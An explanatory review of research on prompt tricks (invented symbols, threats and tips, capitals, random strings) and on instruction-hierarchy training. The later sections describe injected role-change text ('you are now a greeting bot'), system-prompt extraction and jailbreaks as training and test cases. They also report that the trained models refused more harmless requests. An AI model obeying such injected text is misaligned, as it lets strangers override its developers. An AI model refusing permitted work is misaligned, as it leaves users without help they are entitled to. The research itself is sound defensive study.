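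Defining the arrow matters because the model has learned more than one meaning for it. In a graph, "p→q, q→p" describes two points with links in both directions. In logic, it means p and q are either both true or both false. A one-sentence definition lets the user specify which meaning they want.

White and colleagues also describe definitions that are likely to go wrong. If a user says that a comma means "comes before", every ordinary comma in the conversation becomes ambiguous. When they told ChatGPT that "a" would refer to Marie Antoinette, it warned that the word was too common for this to work. They recommend starting a new conversation for each invented language so its definitions don't clash with earlier ones. Their catalogue contains worked examples but no measurements of how often a definition succeeds.

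In *SynthLang*, the programmer ruvnet (2025) proposed a much larger dictionary, with about 30 entries. Σ means "summarise", ↹ means "focus", and ⊕, which van Gassen later used as nonsense, means "combine". Tags such as `[p=5]` are supposed to set a priority level, but they are only text, like SudoLang's constraints.

SynthLang depends on its dictionary, and ruvnet warns that a model may misread the symbols unless it is fine-tuned or taught to interpret them. Yet the sample system prompt contains no definitions and only tells the model that it can interpret SynthLang. The document outlines how to train a model on the language but reports no training results. It claims that SynthLang matched or improved on ordinary prompts in translation, summarisation and classification, but gives no scores.

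SynthLang's main example shows how shortening a prompt can lose part of the request. The English version contains instructions to translate a French sentence about a mountain in spring into Chinese, keep all the detail, and add a short English summary. The SynthLang version marks the French word for "mountain" as a priority and includes an instruction for an English summary, but it has no symbol for "translate" and doesn't specify Chinese as the target language. The only Chinese in the sample reply is the character for "mountain". Ruvnet counts this as a reduction from about 80 tokens to about 25, but the two prompts contain different instructions.

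Ruvnet also calculated the promised speed rather than measuring it, assuming that processing time grows with the square of a prompt's length. On that assumption, a 60-token prompt would take (60/150)² = 16 per cent as long as a 150-token one. Van Gassen's preliminary timings cast some doubt on this, because the nonsense prompts were slower than even the long prose, although by van Gassen's count they were the same length as the MetaGlyph prompts.

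### When a definition contradicts a familiar meaning

The best evidence on whether models apply supplied definitions comes from Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. In their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, they gave eleven models short programs in a simplified version of the programming language C and a complete set of formal rules for what each symbol does, then asked for the final value of every variable.

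In one condition the symbols had their usual meanings. In another, the rules swapped pairs of familiar operators, so "+" meant subtraction, "<" meant "greater than", and so on. In a further condition, the researchers replaced operators and keywords with letters from the script of Caucasian Albanian and defined them only in the prompt's rules. This extinct language is probably rare in most models' training data.

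A small program shows what a swap involves:

```
n = 1;
while (n < 5) {
    n = n + 1;
}
```

With the usual meanings, the loop adds 1 until n reaches 5. With the swapped meanings, the loop never runs because 1 is not greater than 5, so n stays at 1. A model that reads the rules correctly but then applies the usual meanings will answer 5.

The table gives the percentage of 162 human-written programs for which a model got every final value right. The rules here are in the more detailed of the researchers' two formal notations.

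| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 89 | 2 | 59 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24 | 6 | 8 |

For most models, a familiar symbol with a new meaning was much harder than an unfamiliar one. QwQ got 86 per cent of programs right when they used letters from an extinct script, but only 7 per cent when plus meant minus. An unfamiliar letter has no strong learned meaning to compete with the definition.

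Thimmaiah and colleagues tested whether the models had failed because they did not understand the rules. They asked each model to match a formal rule with its description in words, choosing from five options. Most models were nearly perfect, even when the operators had swapped meanings. Recognising a definition was therefore not enough, because the models also had to apply it each time the symbol appeared, and the weaker ones went back to the symbol's usual meaning.

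Step-by-step reasoning did not solve this. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on programs with the usual meanings from 25 to 77 per cent, but its score with swapped operators fell from 5 to 2 per cent. The wording of the definitions sometimes had a larger effect, though whether it helped depended on the model. When the researchers stated the rules in the coarser notation, QwQ's score with swapped operators rose from 7 to 71 per cent, but o3-mini's fell from 63 to 41 per cent.

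Supplying rules could even lower accuracy, since long definitions give a weak model more text to misread. Qwen2.5 32B got half the programs right without rules and a third with the detailed rules for the usual meanings, which it presumably knew already.

The new symbols also lengthened the median human-written program from 81 tokens to 142 with OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-4o-mini, because each rare letter split into several tokens. To test whether this splitting caused the poor results, the researchers tried symbols that each took a single token. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy stayed about the same, at 7.0 per cent compared with 8.4. That comparison covers one weak model, but it suggests that giving a symbol its own token doesn't help if the model doesn't apply the symbol's definition.

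Even the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, struggled with much longer programs. On computer-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, it scored 69 per cent with the usual meanings, 39 per cent with swapped operators and 47 per cent with new symbols. These results concern programs, not rules of conduct, and newer models should do better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, was already almost perfect on the short programs, so a short list of clear definitions should cause today's strongest models little trouble.

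### Symbols learned through training

Training can make a model better at working out what unfamiliar symbols mean. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained models on ordinary classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative, but removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "foo" and "bar". The models could work out what the labels meant only from the solved examples in the prompt.

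The researchers drew the labels at random from about 30,000 symbols, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising that "foo" means positive. They then tested the models on eleven new tasks with labels not used in this training. When the prompt contained instructions but the labels were arbitrary, the largest model, Flan-PaLM 540B, improved from 70.7 to 80.0 per cent. The smallest rose from 42.4, the same as random guessing, to 58.2. However, it lost about 6 points when the prompt had both instructions and ordinary labels, perhaps because the training had made it rely too little on the normal meanings of words.

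Wei and colleagues also reversed the labels, so that the examples marked positive reviews as "negative". Before symbol tuning, the models scored far below chance, which means they mostly kept to the labels' usual meanings, much as the weaker models did with swapped operators. Symbol tuning raised their scores by 26 to 34 points, but on average only to about chance.

Symbol tuning teaches a model a general skill but doesn't give any symbol a fixed meaning. A designer who wanted Σ always to mean "summarise" would have to train the model on examples that use it consistently in that sense.

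### When an invented notation works

A short notation is most likely to work for things that are hard to describe in sentences, such as a network with many links or a table of states. The writer should define each symbol, show it in an example or two, and avoid symbols with a strong competing meaning. A plain word may be a safer label, because it can reinforce the definition each time it appears.

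Whether it saves tokens depends on how often the writer uses it. If an instruction takes p tokens in prose and q in symbols, and the definitions take D, then N instructions in one prompt save

N × (p − q) − D.

By ruvnet's estimate, SynthLang shortens one trading instruction from about 60 tokens to 25, a saving of 35. If each of the 30 dictionary entries took 10 tokens to define, the definitions would add 300 tokens to the prompt, which would then need at least nine such instructions to be shorter overall.

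None of these studies compared a defined symbol with the same definition written as a direct instruction. There is little reason to expect the symbol to strengthen the instruction, since its definition is an ordinary sentence that the model has to follow like any other. For example, a writer could include the line `⟦Ω⟧ file ⊘ del ∎` in a prompt and explain that ⊘ forbids an action and "del" means delete. This would give the model the same information as "Do not delete files", but the prompt would be longer and the model could make a mistake when interpreting the symbols.

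## Threats, tips, random strings and what users believe about them

Some users add a threat or an offer of money to a prompt in the hope of a better answer. Unlike invented symbols, which are usually meant to stand for part of an instruction, these additions contain no information about how to do the task. Models learn from human writing, and people often write more carefully when a lot is at stake, so mentioning high stakes might make a careful answer more likely. Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them".

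### Threats and tips

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this at the Wharton School in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*. They gave 198 very hard science questions from GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro to five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Each question appeared on its own and with each of eight additions. Six were single sentences: a plea saying the question was very important to the user's career, threats to kick a puppy, punch the model or report it to HR, and offers of a thousand-dollar or trillion-dollar tip. Of the two longer additions, one was an email warning that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials. The other cast the model as an expert who needed money for a mother's cancer treatment, and offered $1 billion for good work.

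Each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt, which makes 4,950 replies per prompt on GPQA and 2,500 on MMLU-Pro. Overall, the additions made no meaningful difference.

There were 40 comparisons with the plain question on each benchmark, eight for each model. Five were statistically significant on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro. Chance alone would produce about two on each, so some of the differences are probably real, but 14 of the 15 came from the two Gemini models, and some were drops in score. The email lowered both Gemini models' scores on MMLU-Pro because they responded to the message instead of answering the question.

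The largest gain was nearly 10 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro with the cancer story. That prompt also called the model an expert and asked it to complete the task fully, so the money and the illness may not have contributed to the gain. A control prompt of the same length, with the same request but no story, would have helped to separate the story's effect from that of the rest of the prompt.

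The largest effects were on single questions. An addition to the prompt raised accuracy on one question by 36 percentage points and lowered it on another by 35, and Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which questions would gain from which prompt. Chance may explain much of this. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, with or without a threat, two sets of 25 answers will differ by at least 9 correct answers, or 36 points, about 1.5 per cent of the time. Five models, eight additions and 298 questions give nearly 12,000 comparisons. Most questions would vary less, because a model gets them nearly always right or nearly always wrong. But if the model had a 50 per cent chance of being right in even a tenth of the comparisons, chance would produce about 18 differences that large.

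Gentler emotional appeals don't look much more promising. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) found that encouraging messages written by people changed accuracy by 2.2 per cent, while expressions of insecurity didn't change it. It concludes that any benefit for factual accuracy remains uncertain.

### Rude and polite prompts

Research on tone has produced contradictory results, even within one group. *Mind Your Tone* (2025) reported that models answered multiple-choice questions better after rude prompts. In a follow-up, *Mind Your Tone* (2026), the same group found that neutral prompts did best on GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, then retested both models, along with two Gemini models, and found that a rude prompt did best on GPT-4o and a very rude one on GPT-5-nano.

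The study used 570 MMLU questions and seven tones, each set by a sentence or two before the question. The threat was that the model's environment would "be wiped and permanently terminated" after a wrong answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Neutral | Threat | Best tone | Worst tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 88.7 | Rude, 89.0 | Neutral, 87.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 86.4 | 86.9 | Very rude, 87.0 | Polite, 86.2 |
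| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1 | 88.6 | Neutral, 90.1 | Rude, 87.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.3 | 87.0 | Neutral, 88.3 | Rude, 85.3 |

The threatening prompt did slightly better than the neutral one on both OpenAI models and slightly worse on both Gemini models. The best and worst tones never differed by more than 3 percentage points, or about 17 questions out of 570. Each test ran ten times, but repeating the same questions does little to show whether a difference would hold on new ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the same accuracy in all ten runs.

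Tone seemed to affect the length of replies more than their accuracy. GPT-4o wrote 223 tokens on average after the rude prompt and 270 after the neutral one. However, the rude prompt also told the model not to "give any extra text", and that instruction, rather than the rudeness, may have shortened the replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite received the same instruction but wrote about a third more than after the neutral prompt.

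Other researchers found the opposite of the first result in *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), where very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons on GPT, Gemini and Llama models. Few of the differences were significant on their own. The total is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each very rude score counts twice, once against the neutral prompt and once against the very polite one.

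*Mind Your Tone* (2026) cites an older experiment that tested GPT-4 with prompts at eight levels of politeness. The lowest score, 73.9 per cent, came at level 3 and the highest, 79.1 per cent, at level 4, while the most polite prompt scored 75.8 per cent. If politeness caused the differences, two neighbouring levels would be unlikely to produce both extremes. The particular words in each prompt, or chance, are more likely explanations, so a difference between two prompts is weak evidence about the effect of tone itself.

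### Capitals and emphatic words

Advice on emphasis has changed since the early days of chatbots. *Prompt Design and Engineering* (2024) recommended forceful language with the comment "Believe it or not, all caps and exclamation marks work!" and gave one example in support.

Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more to the system prompt than earlier models did, so Anthropic now warns that a strongly worded rule meant to stop a model from neglecting a tool may make it use the tool too often. The company suggests replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". It also recommends giving the reason for a rule. Instead of writing "NEVER use ellipses", a developer could explain that a text-to-speech program will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce them. However, sample prompts in the same guide contain "DO NOT" and "NEVER" in capitals.

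OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends keeping words such as ALWAYS, NEVER and "must" for rules without exceptions, including safety rules and required output fields. For judgement calls, such as when to search, it recommends rules for making the decision. However, Harvey (2025), in *OpenAI’s 13 Essential Realtime Prompting Tips*, reports that OpenAI recommends capitals for key rules in prompts for its voice model, gpt-realtime.

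All this advice implies that emphasis has an effect, but it doesn't separate the effect of capitals from that of wording. Anthropic's suggested change also removes the words "critical" and "must". Absolute words can also change what a rule means. "ALWAYS search before answering" requires a search even for 2 + 2, so a model that searches is following the rule as written, and putting "always" in lower case wouldn't fix that.

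In the most direct test of capitals, *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) changed only the case of the letters and measured the effect on attention, the set of weights that determines how much each earlier token contributes as a model processes the next one. They tested nine text models and four models that also process images.

In Qwen2.5-7B, putting a passage in capitals raised its share of the model's attention by about 2 percentage points. Alternating case, as in "wRoNg", raised it by up to 2.8 points. The pattern was similar in all seven text models that don't reason before answering.

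Capitals also raised accuracy, by 1.9 points on Qwen and by up to 9 points elsewhere, when the rest of the text was in lower case. But Dillitzer and colleagues used the answer key to decide which passage to capitalise. In a multiple-choice question, presumably only the right option was in capitals, which is a strong hint. A prompt writer can't give that hint without knowing the answer. Accuracy tended to fall when the answer was in lower case and everything around it was in capitals, so standing out was not enough by itself.

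Alternating case attracted the most attention but lowered accuracy, by up to 2.9 points on Qwen and 14 on Llama-3.1-8B. Changes of case typically moved accuracy by less than half a point in the two text models that reason before answering. Both models are small, but if larger reasoning models behave the same way, capitals matter little for the accuracy of today's strongest systems.

None of this measures whether a model breaks a rule less often when the rule is in capitals. A suitable test would give a model several rules at once, capitalise one, and count violations of all of them, because emphasis on one rule might reduce compliance with the others. A placebo version could capitalise an irrelevant sentence.

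### Random strings

An older experiment suggests that when threats or capitals raise a score, their meaning may not be the reason. In *Strings from the Library of Babel*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied separators, the text between a question and the model's answer, such as "Answer:" in the prompt "This is a good movie. Answer:". They replaced the separator with tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary.

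For each of nine text-sorting tasks, they generated 160 random strings, scored each on 64 labelled examples, and tested the best one on a separate set. The table shows average accuracy over the nine tasks, in per cent. The middle column is for an unselected random string.

| Model | "Answer:" | Unselected random string | Best of 160 random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50.5 | 46.9 | 62.3 |
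| GPT-2 XL | 50.3 | 45.1 | 61.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.4 | 60.8 | 75.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.8 | 60.7 | 75.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 74.0 | 73.3 | 75.3 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 65.0 | 61.0 | 66.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.2 | 76.3 | 81.9 |

The selected strings beat "Answer:" by about 10 per cent in relative terms, or 6 percentage points. The unselected string did worse than "Answer:" on every model, so the gain came from the search, not from randomness. "Answer:" was not chosen by a comparable search. The three chat models at the bottom of the table gained only 1 to 3 points, so the effect was already much smaller in the kind of model most people use.

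On a set of news articles, the winning strings for GPT-2 XL from two batches of random text were "Alc messenger SYSTEM precipitation" and "Weird Al". Both scored 79.7 per cent on the examples used for selection, compared with 43.8 for "Answer:". A user who found only the first string might invent an explanation for its score, such as that the word SYSTEM gave the prompt special authority.

The strings also transferred badly between tasks. The best string for GPT-2 XL on one set of film reviews scored 85.9 per cent there but only 43.8 per cent on another set, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. "Answer:" scored 82.8 per cent on that second set. A string with a useful meaning about judging reviews should have helped with both.

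Lu and colleagues also tested random strings on school mathematics with Mistral 7B. The strings averaged 37.8 per cent, almost the same as the 38.3 per cent for "Let's think step by step", a phrase many people use to improve reasoning. The best strings averaged 47.3 per cent, but the researchers seem to have chosen and scored them on the same questions, so this figure includes an unknown amount of luck.

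### How a useless symbol gets a good reputation

Someone using a chatbot at home can also select for luck without noticing, even without scoring 160 strings. Retrying after a failure can make a useless change look effective, as in the earlier example of the capitalised rule. Suppose a model completes a task in 70 per cent of attempts whatever the prompt contains. If 100 users each add a row of stars after a failure, about 70 of them will see the next attempt succeed.

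Running the unchanged prompt again is the simplest check, though a single rerun proves little.

This example assumes that results vary between attempts at the same task. If the model always succeeded on 70 per cent of tasks and always failed on the rest, a retry with useless stars would never work. False beliefs should therefore form most easily about tasks where the model is inconsistent.

Selective sharing also skews the evidence. If 1,000 people each try the stars on three tasks of this kind, about 343 will see three successes (0.7³ = 0.343) and about 27 will see three failures. If people mostly post about their successes, readers will find hundreds of sincere reports that the stars work every time.

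Small real improvements are just as hard to recognise. Let p₁ and p₂ be the success rates of two versions of a prompt. The number of independent trials needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For 70 and 75 per cent, the result is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,250 trials of each version.

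| Success rates to tell apart | Trials needed per version |
|---|---|
| 70% and 90% | 60 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 |
| 70% and 75% | 1,250 |
| 70% and 71% | 32,600 |

Someone who tries a trick twenty times by hand could notice that it ruins the answers, but couldn't reliably notice a 5-point improvement. Confidence in such an improvement must usually come from something other than these trials.

### What users say and do

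The closest evidence on users' beliefs about prompts comes from interviews. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in a web browser and asked about their methods. Almost everyone had a strategy, but the strategies conflicted. Some wrote as much detail as possible, believing that a detailed prompt produces a detailed answer. Others kept prompts short because they believed the system missed details in long ones. A third approach was to write as if to a person.

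Participants had learned these methods mainly by trial and error, but also from friends and social media. Nobody mentioned the vendor's guidance. When Copilot gave a poor answer, participants often blamed themselves for not writing a better prompt. This habit could keep users believing in a useless trick, because they would blame its failures on their own wording.

Many participants also believed that Copilot would give the same answer to the same question later, as long as its sources had not changed. Someone who believes this has little reason to rerun a failed prompt unchanged, and will credit any improvement to whatever they altered. The interviews covered beliefs about the length and wording of prompts but not about tags, capitals or invented symbols, so they only suggest how beliefs about symbols form. With 20 participants from one university, they can't show how common any of these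 beliefs are.

Popular prompts also show what users assume. Gunderson (2025), in *Don't worry about formalities*, studied the "eigenprompt", a set of custom instructions for ChatGPT by a user of the social network X. One version had 7,700 bookmarks. The prompt asks for a casual, irreverent style, and some readers claimed to recognise its output at once. It also tells the model to return "!!!!" if a policy prevents a straightforward response, which assumes the model can detect and report such interference. Gunderson interprets this as a folk theory about how models work and does not test whether the instruction succeeds. The obvious change in style could persuade users that the rest of the prompt works too.

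People may also overrate a tool because they think it contains AI. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) asked 66 people to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. The researchers first told one group that an AI system improved performance, and the other that it made performance worse. They then told participants that the system was adapting the pace to their stress in half of the trials and was off in the other half. No AI was used in any trial.

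Both groups did slightly better when they thought the AI was on. Average reaction time fell from 611 to 604 milliseconds, and accuracy rose from 89.4 to 90.1 per cent. Participants estimated the improvement at about 13 more correct answers in 200, averaged from before and after the task, but it was actually between 1 and 2.

The negative description did not remove the benefit. However, the effect on speed was no larger among people who fully believed in the AI than among those who said afterwards that they had doubted it. If belief caused the improvement, we would expect stronger believers to improve more. The experiment measured expectations of AI, and the participants wrote no prompts, so it only suggests that a user could feel more productive with a favourite prompt that does nothing.

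People can also become more confident in their prompt writing without getting better results. In *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues gave 29 science journalists in Switzerland two hours of training. The journalists used ChatGPT-3.5 to turn a research abstract into a short social media post before and after the training. They rated their own expertise at 3.38 out of 7 before the training and 3.72 after, while their average rating of ChatGPT's helpfulness fell slightly.

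Experts then scored the posts for errors and depth without knowing when the journalists had written them. The average score rose from −1.31 to −0.69 for one article and fell from 0.13 to −0.62 for the other, so average quality across the two hardly changed. The paper's text describes both changes as non-significant, but its table lists p-values below 0.05. Bashardoust and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison, so practice alone might have raised the journalists' confidence. They also measured confidence in a skill, not belief in any particular syntax. The course covered examples, step-by-step reasoning and revising prompts, all of which can have real effects.

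### Glyphs and "spiral" personas

Some online communities have built much more elaborate practices around symbols. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez read posts from hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts whose owners believed that a chatbot had "awakened". Lopez describes a recurring chatbot persona that often brings up spirals, recursion and its own consciousness. Most cases began with GPT-4o in the spring of 2025. Users' experiences ranged from friendly and apparently harmless to severe, and Lopez describes psychosis as the exception.

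Users in these communities share short prompts, which Lopez calls seeds, to bring out such a persona. Many of these prompts contain odd pseudo-code. Users also exchange messages made largely of emojis and alchemical signs, and sometimes treat these symbols as a language that AIs use with each other.

The seeds can have an effect without any hidden command language. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced the expected kind of persona. But most seeds also described or evoked that persona in words, which could have been enough to produce it. The glyphs may add to the effect through associations the model learned from ordinary text. Alchemical signs appear in writing about magic and mysticism, so a prompt full of them makes the model more likely to continue in mystical language.

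Lopez also asked several models to translate one glyph message, telling them only that its intended reader was an AI. Some translations shared themes, such as freedom of thought and the need for community, but Kimi K2 produced practical advice on protecting human imagination while machines help people think, and Claude Sonnet 4 found no meaning. Lopez concluded that the message conveyed something, but poorly, through the everyday meanings of its emojis and a rough grammar of mathematical signs. A chain, for example, can suggest restriction to a person as well as to a model. A command language would need much more than this, because a command has to produce the same specific behaviour each time.

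More contentiously, Lopez treats the persona, not the underlying model, as an agent, and calls its relationship with the user parasitic when it harms the user and helps the persona spread. In a comment on the essay, one reader objected that Lopez says too little about what the users believe. The reader argued that people who think they are helping a sentient being have an understandable reason to post its messages, so "misguided altruism" may describe them better than infection. Lopez replied that a user's good motives don't make the relationship less parasitic, and that an inflated sense of importance, encouraged by the chatbot, also motivates many of them.

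The altruism explanation has the advantage of not requiring a chatbot persona to have interests of its own. Lopez's evidence can't settle the matter, because it consists of public posts, read informally and without a comparison group. It also can't show how common these experiences are or what makes a person likely to have one.

Lopez noticed that many personas used the word "ache" for what seemed to be the lack of continuity between chats, and took this as a possible sign of real experience. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) challenges this inference, pointing out that the models learned from largely the same text and that users copied seeds from one another, so similar wording is to be expected. Models released since then may also have learned the vocabulary from the communities' own posts.

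The critique proposes training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes those posts, then asking both models neutral questions about the gaps between chats. This would be expensive, but a cheaper experiment could test the glyphs themselves by running each seed as written, with its glyphs replaced by unrelated ones, and with no glyphs.

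## Whether role markers give the system prompt priority

Threats, capitals and glyphs reach a model as ordinary text. Role markers are different because developers use them throughout chat training to show whether a message comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. This training should make the markers affect behaviour, and it does. But many developers also rely on them to make a rule in the system prompt override a user's request for the opposite.

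### The instruction hierarchy

The instruction hierarchy is the intended order of authority among messages. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order as system, developer, user, tool. The system message holds the model provider's rules, and the developer message holds the rules of whoever builds an application with the model. Other schemes put both sets of rules in the system prompt.

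In OpenAI's example, a developer tells the model to act as a maths tutor and not to give away answers. The user asks it to solve x² + 2x + 1 = 0 and pleads for just the answer. A model that follows the hierarchy factors the equation and leaves the last step to the user, while a model that ignores it replies "x = −1".

Users' instructions still count when they don't conflict with anything above them. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write this as a rule for narrowing down the permitted replies. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that would satisfy the instructions of role i, counting from the top. Then

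Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one reply satisfies both

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Suppose the system prompt requires English. If the user asks for a short reply, the formula permits only short English replies. If the user asks for French, no reply can satisfy both roles, so the formula discards the user's request. Taken literally, the formula treats all of a role's requests as a single unit, so if a user asked for a short reply in French, it would discard both requests. The sensible reply would be a short one in English, which is presumably what Guo and colleagues intend, since they say elsewhere that the model should ignore the conflicting instructions.

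### How training teaches priority

A role marker gets its meaning from the training examples in which it appeared, so it gives the system prompt priority over the user only if the model was trained that way. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the precedence of system messages as "not directly programmed but learned". If a developer trained a model on conversations in which the assistant always followed the user over the system prompt, the same markers would give the user priority.

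In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI described the first widely known method for training models to give the system prompt priority. They argued that models at the time often gave it no more weight than text from a user or a stranger's web page. To change this, they generated two kinds of training example.

One kind of training example taught the model to combine compatible instructions. The researchers split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines", and placed the pieces in different messages. They then trained the model to give the reply it would have given to the whole request.

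The other kind taught the model to disregard instructions that conflict with a higher-priority message. The model was trained to give the reply it would have given if it had never seen the lower-priority instruction. In one example, the system message asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text is an announcement that the model is now a greeting bot and must output only a greeting. The correct reply is "are, output", the main verbs in that text. If the model could not continue its task at all, it was trained to refuse.

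Wallace and colleagues used these examples to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and compared it with a version trained without them. Resistance to requests to reveal the system prompt improved the most, by 63 per cent. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, rose by more than 30 per cent, although the training examples included no jailbreaks.

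Describing the hierarchy in a system message, with its levels numbered, took much less work than training the model on examples, but it was far less effective. Giving the trained model the same description sometimes improved results a little further.

The training made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests on two tests. One test contained innocent questions about the system prompt, and the other contained permitted requests written in the style of jailbreaks.

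Guo and colleagues' *IH-Challenge* is a more recent version of this training, also from OpenAI. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates replies and a program rewards the good ones. The researchers kept the instructions easy so that failures would come from following the wrong instruction rather than from struggling with a hard one. A system message might require the word "kiwi" or valid JSON, which a short program could check. A second model wrote the conflicting messages and revised them after seeing the first model's replies, so the conflicts became harder as training went on.

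A model could earn many of these rewards by refusing every request that looks suspicious, so some tasks include requests that only seem forbidden. In one, the higher-priority message gives a password and states that it is not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to share the password.

The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 tests from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. In one test, the share of correct replies rose from 84 to 95 per cent when system and user messages conflicted, which still left about one reply in 20 wrong. It rose from 83 to 95 per cent when developer and user messages conflicted, and stayed at 86 per cent when system and developer messages did. The trained model did slightly worse in ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71 to 66 per cent. OpenAI created or adapted most of the tests, but the improvement is large and appears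 in many of them.

Mu and colleagues improved an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, in a similar way. They collected 1,850 system prompts that people had written for real assistants and had another model write roughly ten user messages for each, half of which conflicted with the prompt. After training on these and other data, Llama followed system prompts better than GPT-4o-mini on all their benchmarks, even though OpenAI had trained GPT-4o-mini on the hierarchy. Llama's role markers presumably didn't change, so the improvement came from the examples.

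Mu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model, did worse than their small Llama on every benchmark. R1's template puts the system prompt at the start of the conversation with no marker to identify it. The missing marker may have contributed to the poor results, but they suspect that DeepSeek didn't make obeying system prompts a major goal.

### The same text in different roles

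To isolate the effect of a role marker, an experimenter has to hold the text constant. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, researchers inserted a wrong statement, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into a model's own earlier reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they kept the same request but added an exact copy of the statement as a user message, as a result from a calculator tool, or as a stored memory in a system message.

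The table shows on how many of 30 arithmetic problems each model explicitly named and rejected the mistake. In the user column, the message contained only the statement. In another version, the message began with "Wait".

| Model | Own reasoning only | User message | Tool result | System memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 18 | 1 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5 | 13 | 13 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
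| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 28 | 27 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 20 | 22 | 20 | 27 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 23 | 28 | 24 | 28 |

The study tested 12 combinations of model and task, and some of the tasks were logic puzzles. In ten combinations, the most effective outside role raised the rate significantly, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Choosing the best of four versions exaggerates the smaller gains, but chance can't explain Llama's rise from 0 to 26.

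Comparing the first column with the others overstates the effect of the role, because the other versions contain the mistake twice, and a second copy draws attention to the mistake whoever appears to have written it. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-72B by putting the copy inside brackets or tags that named no role. They attribute part of the increase to the brackets or tags and the rest to the role. Comparing the outside roles with each other avoids the problem, since all of those versions contain the second copy. Llama rejected the mistake 18 times when it appeared to come from a user and once when it appeared to come from a calculator.

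The role therefore affected the models' responses, but not by making them obey. Llama and Qwen challenged the statement most often when it was in a system message, the role that is supposed to carry the most authority. They had been asked to check for errors, so this didn't violate the hierarchy. Models also rarely adopted a wrong statement from an outside role, at most 3.3 per cent of the time. Their resistance disappeared when the researchers added one ordinary sentence telling them to trust the statement without checking it.

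Flagging more errors also did not lead to more correct answers. The models had often worked out the right result even when they did not mention the mistake.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same text in an assistant, user or system message and compared the resulting internal activity in 25 open models. In 13 of them, the activity for the assistant version differed clearly from that for the other two. Editing a small part of that activity could stop a model from recognising its own messages, or make it claim a user's message as its own.

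The distinction between system and user, which the hierarchy depends on, was much weaker in Qwen3.8-27B, the model Li and colleagues describe in most detail. It predicted nearly the same next tokens whether the text came from the system or the user. The internal difference between system and user text also halved from the first third of the message to the last, while the difference between the model's own text and a user's did not shrink. A model that barely separates system text from user text would have little basis for favoring one over the other, though a small difference might be enough to settle a conflict. Li and colleagues tested whether models could distinguish who had written a message, not which of two instructions they would follow.

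### Two ways to tell who is speaking

A model can tell roles apart by structure (the markers and layout around a message) or by content (the message's meaning and style). Content can indicate the role because, for example, short requests usually come from users and JSON usually comes from tools.

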